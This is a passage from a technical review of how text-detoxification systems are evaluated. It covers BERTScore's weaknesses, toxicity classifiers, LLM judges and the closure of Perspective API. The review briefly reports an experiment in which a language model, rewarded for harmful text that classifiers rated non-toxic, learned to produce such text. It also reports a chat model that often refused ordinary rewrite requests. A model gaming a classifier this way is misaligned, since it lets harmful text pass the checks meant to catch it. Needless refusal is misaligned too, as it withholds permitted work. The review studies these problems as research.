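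Among the real systems, CondBERT's rewrites are the most similar to the originals on all three sets, and MaRCo's are the least toxic. The differences in toxicity are small, and a difference of 0.004 on 114 Reddit posts could easily be chance. ParaGeDi has the lowest similarity and the highest toxicity on every set, so changing a sentence more does not necessarily make it less toxic.

The comparison may also favour MaRCo. The team tried 648 combinations of MaRCo's settings on each of the two smaller datasets and kept the one with the best automatic scores. For CondBERT they tried two values of one setting, and for ParaGeDi they switched off the step that generates several versions and selects the best.

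A rewrite can also be both similar to the original and low in toxicity. In one quotation from a blog, the writer complained about how many black people lived in their area. MaRCo deleted only the word "black", which left an ordinary complaint about crowding.

### Light edits, heavy edits and refusals

The gap is wider in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations* by Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024). They used ChatGPT to write non-toxic versions of toxic texts, and toxic versions of non-toxic ones, then trained smaller models on the pairs. Their preferred model, DetoxLLM, is a version of LLaMA-2 that first explains why a text is toxic and then rewrites it. A separate classifier warns the user if the rewrite changes the meaning.

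The training texts came from Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter, and the test texts from seven other sources. The table gives averages over those seven sources for some of the models. A classifier labelled outputs as toxic or non-toxic.

| Model | BERTScore | Non-toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 trained on ParaDetox | 0.969 | 73% |
| BART trained on ParaDetox | 0.965 | 68% |
| BART trained on the new pairs | 0.936 | 89% |
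| DetoxLLM | 0.882 | 96% |
| Alpaca, with no extra training | 0.848 | 49% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat, with no extra training | 0.844 | 98% |

The two models trained on ParaDetox have the highest BERTScores, but more than a quarter of their outputs are still toxic. Khondaker and colleagues suggest that these models learned to make minimal changes, such as deleting a strong word, because ParaDetox contains many such edits. Alpaca does badly on both measures.

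LLaMA-2-Chat's result is misleading because the model often refused to rewrite the text. An apology for not helping is non-toxic but preserves none of the original meaning, yet the model's BERTScore averaged 0.844. On comments from YouTube and Reddit, its BERTScore was slightly higher than DetoxLLM's (0.845 against 0.836). DetoxLLM scored much higher on a separate measure based on sentence embeddings (0.56 against 0.24).

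The gap between BERTScore and the share of non-toxic outputs is biggest on HateCheck, a collection of sentences for testing hate speech detectors. The BART model trained on ParaDetox had a BERTScore of 0.980 on it, but only 24% of its outputs were non-toxic. The same model had the same BERTScore, 0.974, on the YouTube and Reddit comments as on comments from Fox News, although 44% of its outputs were non-toxic for the YouTube and Reddit comments and 78% for the Fox News comments.

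On the ParaDetox test set, by contrast, LLaMA-2 trained on ParaDetox had a BERTScore of 0.967 with 93% of outputs non-toxic, while DetoxLLM had 0.925 with 94%. Outputs could stay close to the original and be non-toxic almost as often, probably because most of the toxicity was in rude words.

Raters graded DetoxLLM's heavier edits above those of the BART model trained on ParaDetox, even though BART had the higher BERTScore. On texts that could be detoxified, they placed 67.5% of DetoxLLM's outputs and 40.6% of BART's in the top two of four grades, which were for non-toxic rewrites that kept the meaning. However, *Text Detoxification* says that DetoxLLM retains little of the original meaning.

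### When two judges of toxicity disagree

*AEGIS* (Park, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) appears to be an exception to the pattern. It describes a system in which a detector marks harmful phrases and grades their intensity, and a general language model uses this information to rewrite the text. If the result misses a set threshold for BERTScore or toxicity, the model revises it, for up to three rounds.

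The toxicity scores come from Perspective API and the team's own detector. An LLM judge, a large language model prompted to rate the texts, also rated how much toxicity each rewrite had removed, from 1 to 5. These are some of the English results:

| System | BERTScore | Toxicity score | Judge's rating of toxicity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS with LLaMA 3.2 (3.3 billion parameters) | 0.91 | 0.32 | 4.43 |
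| BART trained on ParaDetox | 0.91 | 0.34 | 1.53 |
| AEGIS with Qwen 3 (4.3 billion parameters) | 0.85 | 0.60 | 3.76 |
| DetoxLLM | 0.83 | 0.40 | 4.90 |

AEGIS with LLaMA 3.2 has the lowest toxicity and ties for the highest BERTScore, partly because AEGIS is designed to keep revising until the text passes on both measures. The table has no row for the originals, so it does not show how toxic an unedited copy would be.

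The ParaDetox model's output has a slightly lower toxicity score than DetoxLLM's, but according to the judge, the ParaDetox model removed hardly any toxicity and DetoxLLM removed almost all of it. In Korean, the smallest LLaMA version had the highest BERTScore (0.89) and the lowest toxicity score (0.34), but the judge gave it the worst ratings for both meaning and toxicity removed. The most similar systems are therefore also among the least toxic if the classifier is right, but the judge's ratings imply that one of them barely changed the toxicity.

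The MaRCo results are fragile too. In *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) reran MaRCo, CondBERT and ParaGeDi on toxic texts from the same three sources, using a different classifier. This time MaRCo's rewrites were the most toxic on every dataset and CondBERT's the least. On DynaHate, for example, average toxicity was 0.30 for MaRCo, 0.14 for ParaGeDi and 0.10 for CondBERT.

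The human ratings also conflict. In the MaRCo team's test, people picked MaRCo's rewrite as less toxic 2.2 times as often as they picked CondBERT's. But when Bhan and colleagues asked five annotators to rank rewrites of 20 texts from each dataset, CondBERT's ranked least toxic on DynaHate and the microaggressions blog.

The similarity ranking also differed between the two studies. Bhan and colleagues measured similarity with the cosine between sentence embeddings instead of BERTScore. They found that ParaGeDi's output was the most similar to the original text of the three systems on two datasets, and level with CondBERT's on the third. ParaGeDi may score worse on BERTScore because it paraphrases, while BERTScore matches individual tokens. The studies also used different selections of text, so the choice of metric may not be the only reason for the difference.

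### A narrow range of scores

BERTScores fall within a narrow range in all these tables. MaRCo's scores range from 0.912 to 0.964, and the averages in the DetoxLLM table range from 0.844 to 0.969, while the share of non-toxic outputs ranges from 49% to 98%.

Raw BERTScores make differences in similarity look unimportant. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* describes MaRCo as "on par" with CondBERT at preserving meaning because their average BERTScores are within 2.5% of each other. On DynaHate, the raw scores are 0.936 and 0.950. Rescaled with the usual RoBERTa-large baseline of 0.831, they become 0.62 and 0.70, which looks like a noticeable difference.

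The narrow band matters more when researchers add similarity and toxicity together, as Park (2026) does in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help*. The study compares two prompts for the same language model. One lists the harmful phrases with an instruction to change only those, while the other lets the model rewrite the whole sentence. The test set is 300 hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators marked the harmful words. Toxicity reduction is the original post's Perspective API score minus the rewrite's.

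| Model | Phrases only: BERTScore | Phrases only: toxicity reduction | Whole sentence: BERTScore | Whole sentence: toxicity reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.954 | 0.229 | 0.880 | 0.485 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.919 | 0.380 | 0.870 | 0.513 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.901 | 0.391 | 0.851 | 0.557 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.900 | 0.399 | 0.850 | 0.561 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.879 | 0.468 | 0.858 | 0.544 |

For every model, changing only the marked phrases gave a higher BERTScore and removed less toxicity. Across these ten pairs of averages, the correlation between BERTScore and toxicity reduction is −0.99, so in this experiment BERTScore was almost a measure of how little toxicity a system had removed. An unedited copy would get the highest BERTScore and remove no toxicity.

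Park combines the measures using a weight λ between 0 and 1:

combined score = λ × toxicity reduction + (1 − λ) × BERTScore

On a smaller set of 30 posts, phrase-only editing averaged 0.911 for BERTScore and 0.424 for toxicity reduction. Whole-sentence rewriting averaged 0.862 and 0.527. With λ = 0.6, the results depend on whether the BERTScores are raw, as in Park's study, or rescaled with the 0.831 baseline:

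| | Combined score, raw BERTScore | Combined score, rescaled BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases only | 0.619 | 0.444 |
| Whole sentence | 0.661 | 0.390 |
| Unedited copy | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Whole-sentence rewriting ranks first with raw scores but last with rescaled ones, below an unchanged copy of the original text. Park warns that λ does not make the two measures count equally, because their scores vary by different amounts. Readers cannot see this problem when a paper publishes only a combined score.

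Park showed 31 people both versions of 60 texts, including those 30 posts. The whole-sentence version got the most votes on 39 texts and the phrase-only version on 15, with no clear winner on the other six. The most common reason people gave for choosing the whole-sentence version was that the phrase-only version had not removed enough harm. In one example, the phrase-only edit deleted a swear word but still called somebody "a waste of space". The most common reason for choosing the phrase-only version was that the whole-sentence version had changed too much, so the phrase-only version's higher BERTScore sometimes reflected a real advantage.

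The AEGIS paper contains a similar test with a different result. Marking the harmful phrases raised BERTScore from 0.82 to 0.90 and lowered the toxicity score from 0.84 to 0.35, so both measures improved. But the detector that marked the phrases also contributed to the toxicity scores, which could exaggerate the benefit. The LLM judge scored the rewrites made without the marked phrases slightly higher for toxicity removal, at 4.37 against 4.00.

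### One name for several calculations

These papers may not all calculate BERTScore the same way. The MaRCo paper's appendix describes it as "the cosine distance between model sentence embeddings", which would mean one vector per sentence. By that description, lower scores would be better, but the paper treats higher scores as better.

However, the appendix links to Hugging Face code that calls the standard BERTScore package, which matches individual tokens. MaRCo's figures are therefore probably ordinary BERTScores, described incorrectly. They are also probably not rescaled, since this code leaves rescaling off by default. The paper does not specify whether they are precision, recall or F1. Bhan and colleagues make a similar mistake when they list BERTScore as a comparison of sentence-level embeddings.

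It is harder to tell how DetoxLLM computed its similarity scores. Instead of BERTScore's default encoder, Khondaker and colleagues used a RoBERTa-large model trained with SimCSE, a method that teaches a model to give similar sentences similar vectors. They may have compared one vector per sentence or matched token embeddings as BERTScore usually does. A model that often refused still scored about 0.84, which is indirect evidence of token matching, because models trained to compare sentences usually give unrelated texts a much lower cosine similarity.

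The AEGIS paper does not name its BERTScore encoder or mention rescaling. Its scores for the Qwen versions are about 0.85 in English and between 0.61 and 0.65 in Chinese and Korean. The lower scores may reflect different encoders as much as worse rewriting.

Some researchers use BERTScore to measure fluency. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025), for example, compares rewrites with human references using BERTScore F1, lists the result under fluency, and measures content preservation separately.

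MaRCo's score of 0.936 on DynaHate and DetoxLLM's score of 0.882 do not show that MaRCo preserves meaning better, because the data differ and the calculations may differ too. Comparisons within one table are safer because the researchers presumably scored every system the same way.

### What averages cannot show

These tables refute the claim that a high average BERTScore means little toxicity is left. The HateCheck result refutes it unless the classifier misjudged a large share of the outputs. But averages do not show which sentences stayed toxic.

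Suppose 100 hateful sentences each have a toxicity of 0.8. One system lowers the toxicity of every sentence to 0.2, and each rewrite has a BERTScore of 0.94. Another system returns 25 sentences unchanged and lowers the toxicity of the other 75 to zero, and each of those 75 rewrites has a BERTScore of 0.92. Both systems average 0.2 for toxicity and 0.94 for BERTScore, even though the second left a quarter of the hateful sentences unchanged.

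Yuan and colleagues found that BART tends to repeat its input when it has not been trained for the task. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024) includes an unchanged copy of the toxic input among its baselines.

Two measures can also be strongly related on average but weakly related or unrelated across individual texts. In Park's set of 30 posts, the phrase-only edit had the higher BERTScore for 26 and the larger toxicity reduction for seven, so it must have done better on both measures for at least three.

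*Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) reports results for a related task, toning down emotionally charged writing. Across individual texts, the correlation between the reduction in intensity and the similarity to the original was −0.039 in one mode and −0.046 in the other, so texts toned down more were no less similar to their originals. The study measured emotional intensity rather than toxicity, and it used sentence embeddings rather than BERTScore to measure similarity. The same check would be possible for detoxification if papers published the similarity and toxicity scores for every rewrite.

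## How well does BERTScore track preserved meaning when the wording must change?

Researchers who report BERTScore alongside toxicity assume that it at least measures preserved content. They can check this by asking people to rate how well each rewrite keeps the original's content, then correlating those ratings with BERTScore. The 2019 tests did this mainly for translations. For rewrites, the correlation depends heavily on which sentences researchers test. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) found an average correlation of 0.69 on existing data and 0.11 on rewrites they had built to be difficult.

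### A good result on existing rewrites

Pauli and colleagues compared eight measures of content preservation: BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore, BLEURT (a BERT model with extra training in judging pairs of sentences), the cosine between LaBSE sentence embeddings, QuestEval (which generates questions about the texts and compares the answers), an LLM judge based on Llama 3, and a new method of their own. For BERTScore they used the DeBERTa model that its documentation recommends, which should work better than the default.

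The existing data came from five earlier studies in which people rated the output of rewriting systems. The systems changed the sentiment of a review, its formality, the tone of an inappropriate argument, the technical level of a medical text or the difficulty of a sentence. BERTScore between the rewrite and the original correlated with people's ratings of content preservation at between 0.53 (sentiment) and 0.80 (formality), and it had the best average rank of all the measures. The average correlation was 0.68 for BLEURT, 0.64 for the Llama judge and 0.57 for BLEU.

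BERTScore worked less well when it compared the rewrite with a human reference instead of the original. On the formality data, its correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.51. On the arguments, it fell from 0.70 to 0.38.

The correlations were lower when people wrote the rewrites. The average correlation over three such datasets was 0.45 for BERTScore and 0.59 for the Llama judge. Some of this drop is probably statistical. Human rewrites seldom contain serious mistakes, so their ratings vary less and the rewrites are harder to rank with any measure.

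### Rewrites that separate wording from content

Pauli and colleagues suspected that the existing data made the similarity measures look better than they were, so they built a test set of 500 rewrites, two for each original. One rewrite changes the style a lot and varies the wording but keeps the content. The other changes the style a little and stays close to the original's wording, but swaps, omits or invents a key fact.

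In one example, the researchers had to make the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" more positive. In the faithful version, the two presidents "strengthen important ties over lunch". In the other, the Chinese president "enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady". The second version is closer to the original in wording but changes who the Chinese president has lunch with.

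GPT-4o-mini wrote 400 of the rewrites, which made headlines catchier, emails politer, requests more persuasive and informal sentences formal. The researchers wrote the other 100, 50 to change sentiment and 50 to detoxify text from ParaDetox. Three people rated each rewrite from 1 to 5 for content and for style. They agreed well on content, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

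| Rewrites tested | BERTScore | BLEU | BLEURT | Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System output (average of five datasets) | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Human rewrites (average of three datasets) | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| New test set, all 500 | 0.11 | −0.17 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| New test set, 50 detoxified sentences | −0.07 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

BERTScore's correlation of −0.07 on detoxification is not significantly different from zero. With 50 samples, the 95% confidence intervals are about −0.34 to 0.21 for BERTScore and 0.55 to 0.83 for the judge. These intervals are rough because the rewrites come in pairs, but they don't overlap. BERTScore did somewhat better on politeness (0.28) and formality (0.25), and much worse on sentiment (−0.38).

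### Why the two kinds of data disagree

Here is an invented original with two rewrites of the same kinds:

- Original: "this idiot mayor raised the bus fares again"
- Faithful: "Once more the mayor has made bus travel dearer, and I think that was a poor decision"
- Wrong: "this mayor lowered the bus fares again"

BERTScore would almost certainly score the wrong rewrite higher than the faithful one. The wrong rewrite keeps six of the original's eight words, and "lowered" is likely to match "raised" well, as antonyms often do. The faithful rewrite uses "dearer", "think" and "decision", which must be matched to different words in the original.

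Such pairs seem to be uncommon in the older data. Pauli and colleagues suggest that the successful outputs happened to be very similar to their originals and the unsuccessful ones dissimilar. The human ratings they report fit this, since fluency and content ratings correlated at 0.71 in the formality data and 0.76 in one set of simplified sentences. Output that had lost its content was therefore usually badly written too. A metric can do well on such data by detecting damaged output, even if it can't distinguish a good paraphrase from one that changes the meaning.

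The new test set deliberately reverses the usual link between similar wording and preserved content. A measure that tracked only wording should therefore get a negative correlation, as BLEU did. BERTScore's contextual embeddings seem to have offset that bias but done little else. Its correlation of 0.11 is not an estimate of its performance in ordinary use, nor is 0.69 an estimate of its performance on careful rewrites that contain a wrong fact.

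For hateful text, the difficult case is probably becoming the more common one. Older systems often produced garbled sentences, but current language models write fluently and reword heavily, as in El-Haj's Arabic dataset. When nearly every rewrite is fluent, an evaluator mostly needs to know whether it still makes the same claim.

### Conditioning a metric on the intended change

BERTScore does not account for what the system was supposed to change, so removing "idiot" and replacing "raised" with "lowered" both reduce the similarity score. Pauli and colleagues argue that a measure of content preservation has to take the requested change into account. It should ignore differences that the request explains and penalise the rest.

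The prompt for the Llama judge names the style and states that content unrelated to it should ideally survive. The judge then gives a rating from 1 to 5. If the request is to make the sentence about the mayor less toxic, the judge can treat the loss of "idiot" as part of the requested change.

Their own method uses a smaller Llama model, with three or eight billion parameters, and does not ask it for a rating. The model instead calculates how probable each token of the rewrite is under three instructions: rewrite the original in the new style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. The method keeps the highest of the three probabilities for each of the n tokens:

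content score = (1 ÷ n) × Σᵢ log max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat)

A token gets a low value only if none of the three instructions makes it likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the wrong rewrite "lowered" has a probability of 0.001 and the other six words 0.9 each. The content score is (6 × log 0.9 + log 0.001) ÷ 7 = −1.08, using natural logarithms. If every word of the faithful rewrite has a probability of 0.4, its score is −0.92, which is higher. Because of the logarithm, a single very unlikely word lowers the content score sharply, while in BERTScore the word's similarity to some other word limits the drop. An unchanged copy still gets a high score by design, because it preserves the content.

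With the eight-billion-parameter model, this method correlated with the ratings at 0.57 on the new test set and 0.49 on its detoxification part. On sentiment the correlation was only 0.09 and not significant, so a method that takes the intended style into account can still track the ratings poorly.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of telling the judge which style was requested. The Llama judge also differs from BERTScore in size and training, and it reads the two sentences together. Pauli and colleagues tried several wordings of the prompt, but apparently none that left out the style. Like BERTScore, BLEURT has no information about the requested change, yet it reached 0.45 on the detoxified sentences, close to the 0.49 of Pauli and colleagues' own method. Some of BERTScore's weakness on this set must therefore have other causes.

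The size of the judge is unclear too. It is a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters in the tables but eight billion in the appendix. *Mind the Style Gap*, the version that the same three researchers published in November 2025, makes the larger size more likely. In that version, their small-model method agrees with people better than prompting a model of similar size does, which would be hard to reconcile with 0.57 against 0.82 if the earlier judge had also been small. The later version keeps the main conclusion that existing test data makes similarity measures look better than they are. Protasov and colleagues also warn, in introducing their nine-language study, that automatic metrics often correlate poorly with human judgement.

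### Fifty-seven measures on real detoxified sentences

The new test set contains only 50 detoxified sentences, all written by the researchers. *A large-scale computational study of content preservation measures for text style transfer* (Babakov, Dale and colleagues, 2022) is the best source for larger samples of real output. It compares 57 measures on 19 datasets of paraphrases and style transfer. Two of the datasets cover detoxification: Tox600, with 600 pairs from the systems that Dale and colleagues tested in 2021, and CAE, with 500 pairs from another 2021 study. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rank orders, between the measures and human ratings of content.

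| Measure | Tox600 | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore with DeBERTa | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| BERTScore with RoBERTa-large | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| BERTScore with multilingual BERT | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| BLEU | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| LaBSE | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| BLEURT (best version on Tox600) | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Mutual Implication Score | 0.61 | 0.40 |

On CAE, BERTScore came close to the best of the 57 measures, which reached only 0.48. On Tox600 it was well behind the best measures, and its performance depended heavily on the model used. With RoBERTa-large, the package's default for English, BERTScore was only slightly better than BLEU, and with multilingual BERT it was slightly worse. A detoxification paper that uses the default may therefore be using a noticeably weaker measure of content than the one Pauli and colleagues tested.

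LaBSE's low correlations matter for the Tatar system Tatoxa, which uses LaBSE to select and evaluate its rewrites. Both datasets are in English, though, so LaBSE may perform differently in Tatar.

Babakov and colleagues also used the metrics to rank whole systems. On Tox600, people rated ParaGeDi highest for content (0.65), followed by CondBERT (0.64) and Mask-and-Infill (0.59), another system that masks words and fills the gaps. Their BERTScores with DeBERTa were 0.76, 0.83 and 0.87, the reverse order. ParaGeDi again seems to have scored lower because it paraphrases. The human ratings of ParaGeDi and CondBERT are nearly tied, so the clearer error is Mask-and-Infill, which has the highest BERTScore and the lowest content rating.

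Across six datasets with several systems each, the rank correlation between BERTScore and human judgments averaged 0.55, and BERTScore gave the best system the top score in three datasets. BLEU's correlation averaged 0.10, and it gave the best system the top score in one dataset. BLEURT's averaged 0.92, and it did so in five.

The team's own measure, the Mutual Implication Score, builds on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If the original implies the rewrite, the rewrite has probably added nothing, and if the rewrite implies the original, it has probably left nothing out. The model processes the two sentences together in both orders and combines the results. BERTScore computes each sentence's embeddings separately, so the embeddings cannot reflect a contradiction with the other sentence.

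A strict test of implication works poorly when the task is to change the meaning. On two datasets in which systems had reversed the opinion in a review, a DeBERTa inference model's scores had correlations of −0.04 and 0.13 with people's content ratings, compared with 0.42 and 0.33 for BERTScore with DeBERTa. A negative review doesn't follow from a positive one, so the inference model penalised every successful rewrite. It would also penalise a rewrite that withdrew a hateful claim about a group but kept the complaint behind it. The inference model measures meaning strictly but fails because it has no information about the intended change, so these results support conditioning more directly than the comparison with the Llama judge does.

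### Small edits that change the meaning

The tests with antonyms showed that BERTScore can miss a single wrong word. Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, studied a wider range of errors in English translations from German. For each sentence, they had two correct translations and one machine translation with errors, and they counted how often a correct translation got a higher BERTScore than the one with errors.

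The result depended on which correct translation was used as the reference. One was written without looking at the machine translation. The other was a post-edit, in which a person corrected the errors in the machine translation and kept the rest of its wording.

| Error in the machine translation | Independent translation as reference | Post-edit as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word choice | 98.2% | 46.2% |
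| Missing word | 97.0% | 46.3% |
| Wrong word order | 97.0% | 44.4% |
| Wrong inflection | 100% | 50.0% |
| Untranslated word | 100% | 72.7% |

With the independent reference, BERTScore almost always scored the correct sentence above the faulty one. With the post-edit as the reference, the faulty sentence used nearly the same words as the reference, while the correct one used different words. BERTScore then did no better than chance (50%), except when the faulty sentence still contained a German word. It still did much better than BLEU, which was right less than 50% of the time for every type of error with the independent reference and less than 13% with the post-edit.

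Detoxification resembles the post-edit condition whenever the original text is used as the reference. A lightly edited output keeps most of the original's words, even when one of the edits is a mistake, but an output rewritten from scratch does not.

A damaging error can be as small as one missing word. In one example, the post-edit is about "Women in Burkina Faso who are branded as witches". The machine had left out "who", which turned a description of some women into what reads as a claim that women in Burkina Faso generally are branded as witches. Hateful claims often generalize in this way, and a rewriting system could create one by dropping "who", "some" or "a few".

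BERTScore did particularly poorly on grammatical words like these in another of Hanna and Bojar's datasets, which sorts sentences by linguistic difficulty. It scored the correct translation above the incorrect one in all the examples with ambiguous words, but in only 43% of those that tested function words, such as the tag in "You're crazy, aren't you?" Some categories had very few examples, so the percentages are imprecise. Over all categories, BERTScore was right 75.5% of the time and BLEU 36.2%.

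A third experiment used essays by learners of English, each corrected independently by several annotators. On average, BERTScore was higher for a corrected sentence than for the same sentence with errors left in, and it fell as errors increased, but the differences were tiny. The average rescaled score was 0.850 for fully corrected sentences, 0.841 with one error left in, and 0.812 with five. The pairs of correct translations in the post-editing data averaged only 0.587, because two people had worded them differently. The datasets are not strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a change of wording can lower the score much more than a few mistakes do.

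### A missing "not"

Hanna and Bojar cite earlier studies in which BERT was insensitive to negation in some settings and represented numbers imprecisely, but their own results have no separate category for either. The way the score is calculated still shows why "not" is a risk.

Suppose somebody defends a group rudely by writing "those refugees are not thieves, you moron". In this invented example, words that the original and the rewrite share match at 0.98, and a deleted word has a best match of 0.60. For the last rewrite, assume that every word matches at 0.75.

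| Rewrite | Meaning | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| those refugees are not thieves | kept | 0.92 |
| those refugees are thieves | reversed | 0.89 |
| nobody should accuse these families of stealing | kept | 0.75 |

A system that deletes "not" along with the insult turns a defence of refugees into an accusation against them. Its rewrite scores far above the faithful rewording and 0.03 below the correct deletion, and that 0.03 gap would be smaller in a longer sentence.

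The opposite error, a high score for a rewrite that loses the original meaning, is harder to catch. Suppose the original is "people like that are not welcome here" with an insult attached, and the rewrite is "people like that are welcome here". BERTScore would be high because nearly every word survives, and a toxicity classifier should pass the rewrite because it is harmless. Yet the rewrite expresses a view that the writer rejects.

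A model trained on inference is more likely to catch such reversals. PAWS, the collection of sentence pairs with swapped words, is a similar test. On the two PAWS datasets that Babakov and colleagues used, BERTScore with DeBERTa correlated with the human labels at 0.40 and 0.46. A DeBERTa inference model, which scored only whether the second sentence followed from the first, reached 0.54 and 0.64, which is better but still leaves many errors.

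### The case for using BERTScore anyway

Few evaluators work with sentences designed to make a metric fail. On the ordinary outputs that Pauli and colleagues collected, no other measure had a better average rank than BERTScore. It also ranked whole systems reasonably well, with a Kendall's tau against human rankings of 0.87 for the six systems that rewrote arguments and 0.71 for the systems that changed formality.

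BERTScore also takes little compute and gives the same result each time if the settings are the same. The Llama judge's results varied with the prompt. Across four versions, its correlation with human judgments ranged from 0.17 to 0.36 on the sentiment outputs and from 0.43 to 0.62 on the arguments. BERTScore's correlations on the same data were 0.53 and 0.70. But the judge was most reliable on the new test set, where BERTScore failed, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.83 for all four prompts.

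BERTScore is a sensible first filter for a developer who compares many versions of a system every day. A rewrite with a very low score has often lost its content or changed the subject, so it is worth reading. Among rewrites with high scores, small differences are weak evidence of which one preserves the claim, and a rewrite with a wrong name or a missing "not" can score near the top.

Hanna and Bojar similarly suggest that, because BERTScore is so sensitive to style, it may be better suited to comparing very different systems than to comparing several candidates from one system. HCDIR and SafeSpeech use it to compare candidates from one system.

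## What must be measured beside BERTScore to show that the hate is gone?

BERTScore compares a rewrite with another sentence, so evaluators must measure separately whether the rewrite is hateful. They can run a toxicity classifier on it, prompt an LLM judge or ask people. Classifiers and LLM judges are both weakest on hate expressed in ordinary words, where BERTScore does not help either.

### Toxicity classifiers

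Most toxicity classifiers are language models with extra training on labelled sentences. In *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*, Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024) describe making one for that year's competition by training XLM-R, a multilingual model, on 5,000 sentences per language, half toxic and half neutral. A text's non-toxicity score is 1 minus the classifier's estimate of the probability that the text is toxic.

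Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, explain that Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective API, normalised its scores on data with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts. A score of 0.8 therefore reflects the model's confidence that a text is toxic, assuming that half of all texts are toxic. It doesn't measure severity or how many readers would object, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 doesn't mean that half the harm has gone.

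Classifiers work best on insults and swearing. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that current models detect explicit hate relatively well, but that implicit hate is far harder to detect because it depends on irony, euphemism, coded language or outside knowledge. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers rewarded a language model for harmful text that classifiers rated non-toxic, and the model learned to produce a variety of such text. A rewriting system that keeps whichever candidate a classifier rates cleanest can also favour harmful text that the classifier misses, though less strongly.

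The opposite error is to flag harmless text because it names a group. *Lost in Moderation* tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries and found that they often relied on identity words such as "black" to predict hate. All five missed too much implicit hate that lacked such words, especially hate against LGBTQIA+ people, although OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better. They also flagged too many reclaimed slurs, replies opposing hate, and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim or LGBTQIA+ people. Perspective API had the same problem in Jigsaw's own early tests, where it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic.

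In detoxification, these two errors can reward the wrong edit. The scores below are invented.

| Sentence | Hostile? | Non-toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Families from the mosque should not live on our street | yes | 0.45 |
| Certain families should not live on our street | yes | 0.90 |
| Families from the mosque held a party on our street | no | 0.70 |

Deleting "from the mosque" doubles the non-toxicity but keeps the hostility. The harmless sentence about a party scores below the vaguer hostile one.

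Toxicity scores also vary by language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Perspective API gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A system that returned such Hindi insults unchanged would score as nearly non-toxic. Translating everything into English before scoring might help, but Dan and colleagues warn that translation can introduce or hide toxicity.

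### The closure of Perspective API

Many toxicity figures in detoxification papers come from Perspective API, including those for MaRCo and for Park's comparison of two prompts. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not offer direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw gives reduced demand for a standalone tool as one reason for ending the service.

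Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. They conclude that benchmarks based on the API will become irreproducible after it closes. Nobody will be able to recompute an old score or put a new system on the same scale.

Its results were already hard to reproduce, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a full record of changes. In 2023, researchers used a newer version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a widely used benchmark.

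A published fall in toxicity is meaningful only if the same version of the toxicity classifier scored the originals and the rewrites. If a 2022 system got an average toxicity of 0.28 and a 2026 system gets 0.25 on the same sentences, the difference may come from retraining of the classifier between those years.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective API scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. This archive can preserve scores for existing originals but cannot provide them for new rewrites. The researchers recommend using it only for historical comparison, and using human labels or calibrated open-weight classifiers, which anyone can download and keep, for new work.

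None of the reviewed replacements for Perspective API has both a fixed version and a clear definition of what it measures. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective API's 18. According to its documentation, it rates profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the model's name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let the user define harm in a prompt, so an evaluator can test for hate rather than rudeness, but the result then depends on who wrote the definition.

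### LLM judges

An LLM judge can also use a definition of hate and process the original, the rewrite and any context together. In principle, it could detect that "certain families" still refers to the families from the mosque.

LLM judges share some of the classifiers' weaknesses. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* cites a finding that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, frequently misread hate expressed through metaphor. *When to Invoke* (2026) describes bias in LLMs' toxicity scores when a text mentions demographic groups. Models often rely on superficial associations with group names, which makes their judgments of implicit hate inconsistent. Newer models may do better, but evaluators need to test that on data like their own.

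Changing the scoring method can change which system wins. The organisers of the 2025 competition scored every entry automatically and later rescored them with an LLM judge. The system in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* had the best automatic average for the nine languages with human training pairs and for the six without. The LLM judge ranked it third in both groups, behind the human rewrites and one other system. Part of the drop may be because GemDetox wrote three candidates per sentence and kept the one with the best joint score, the same measure that the automatic ranking used.

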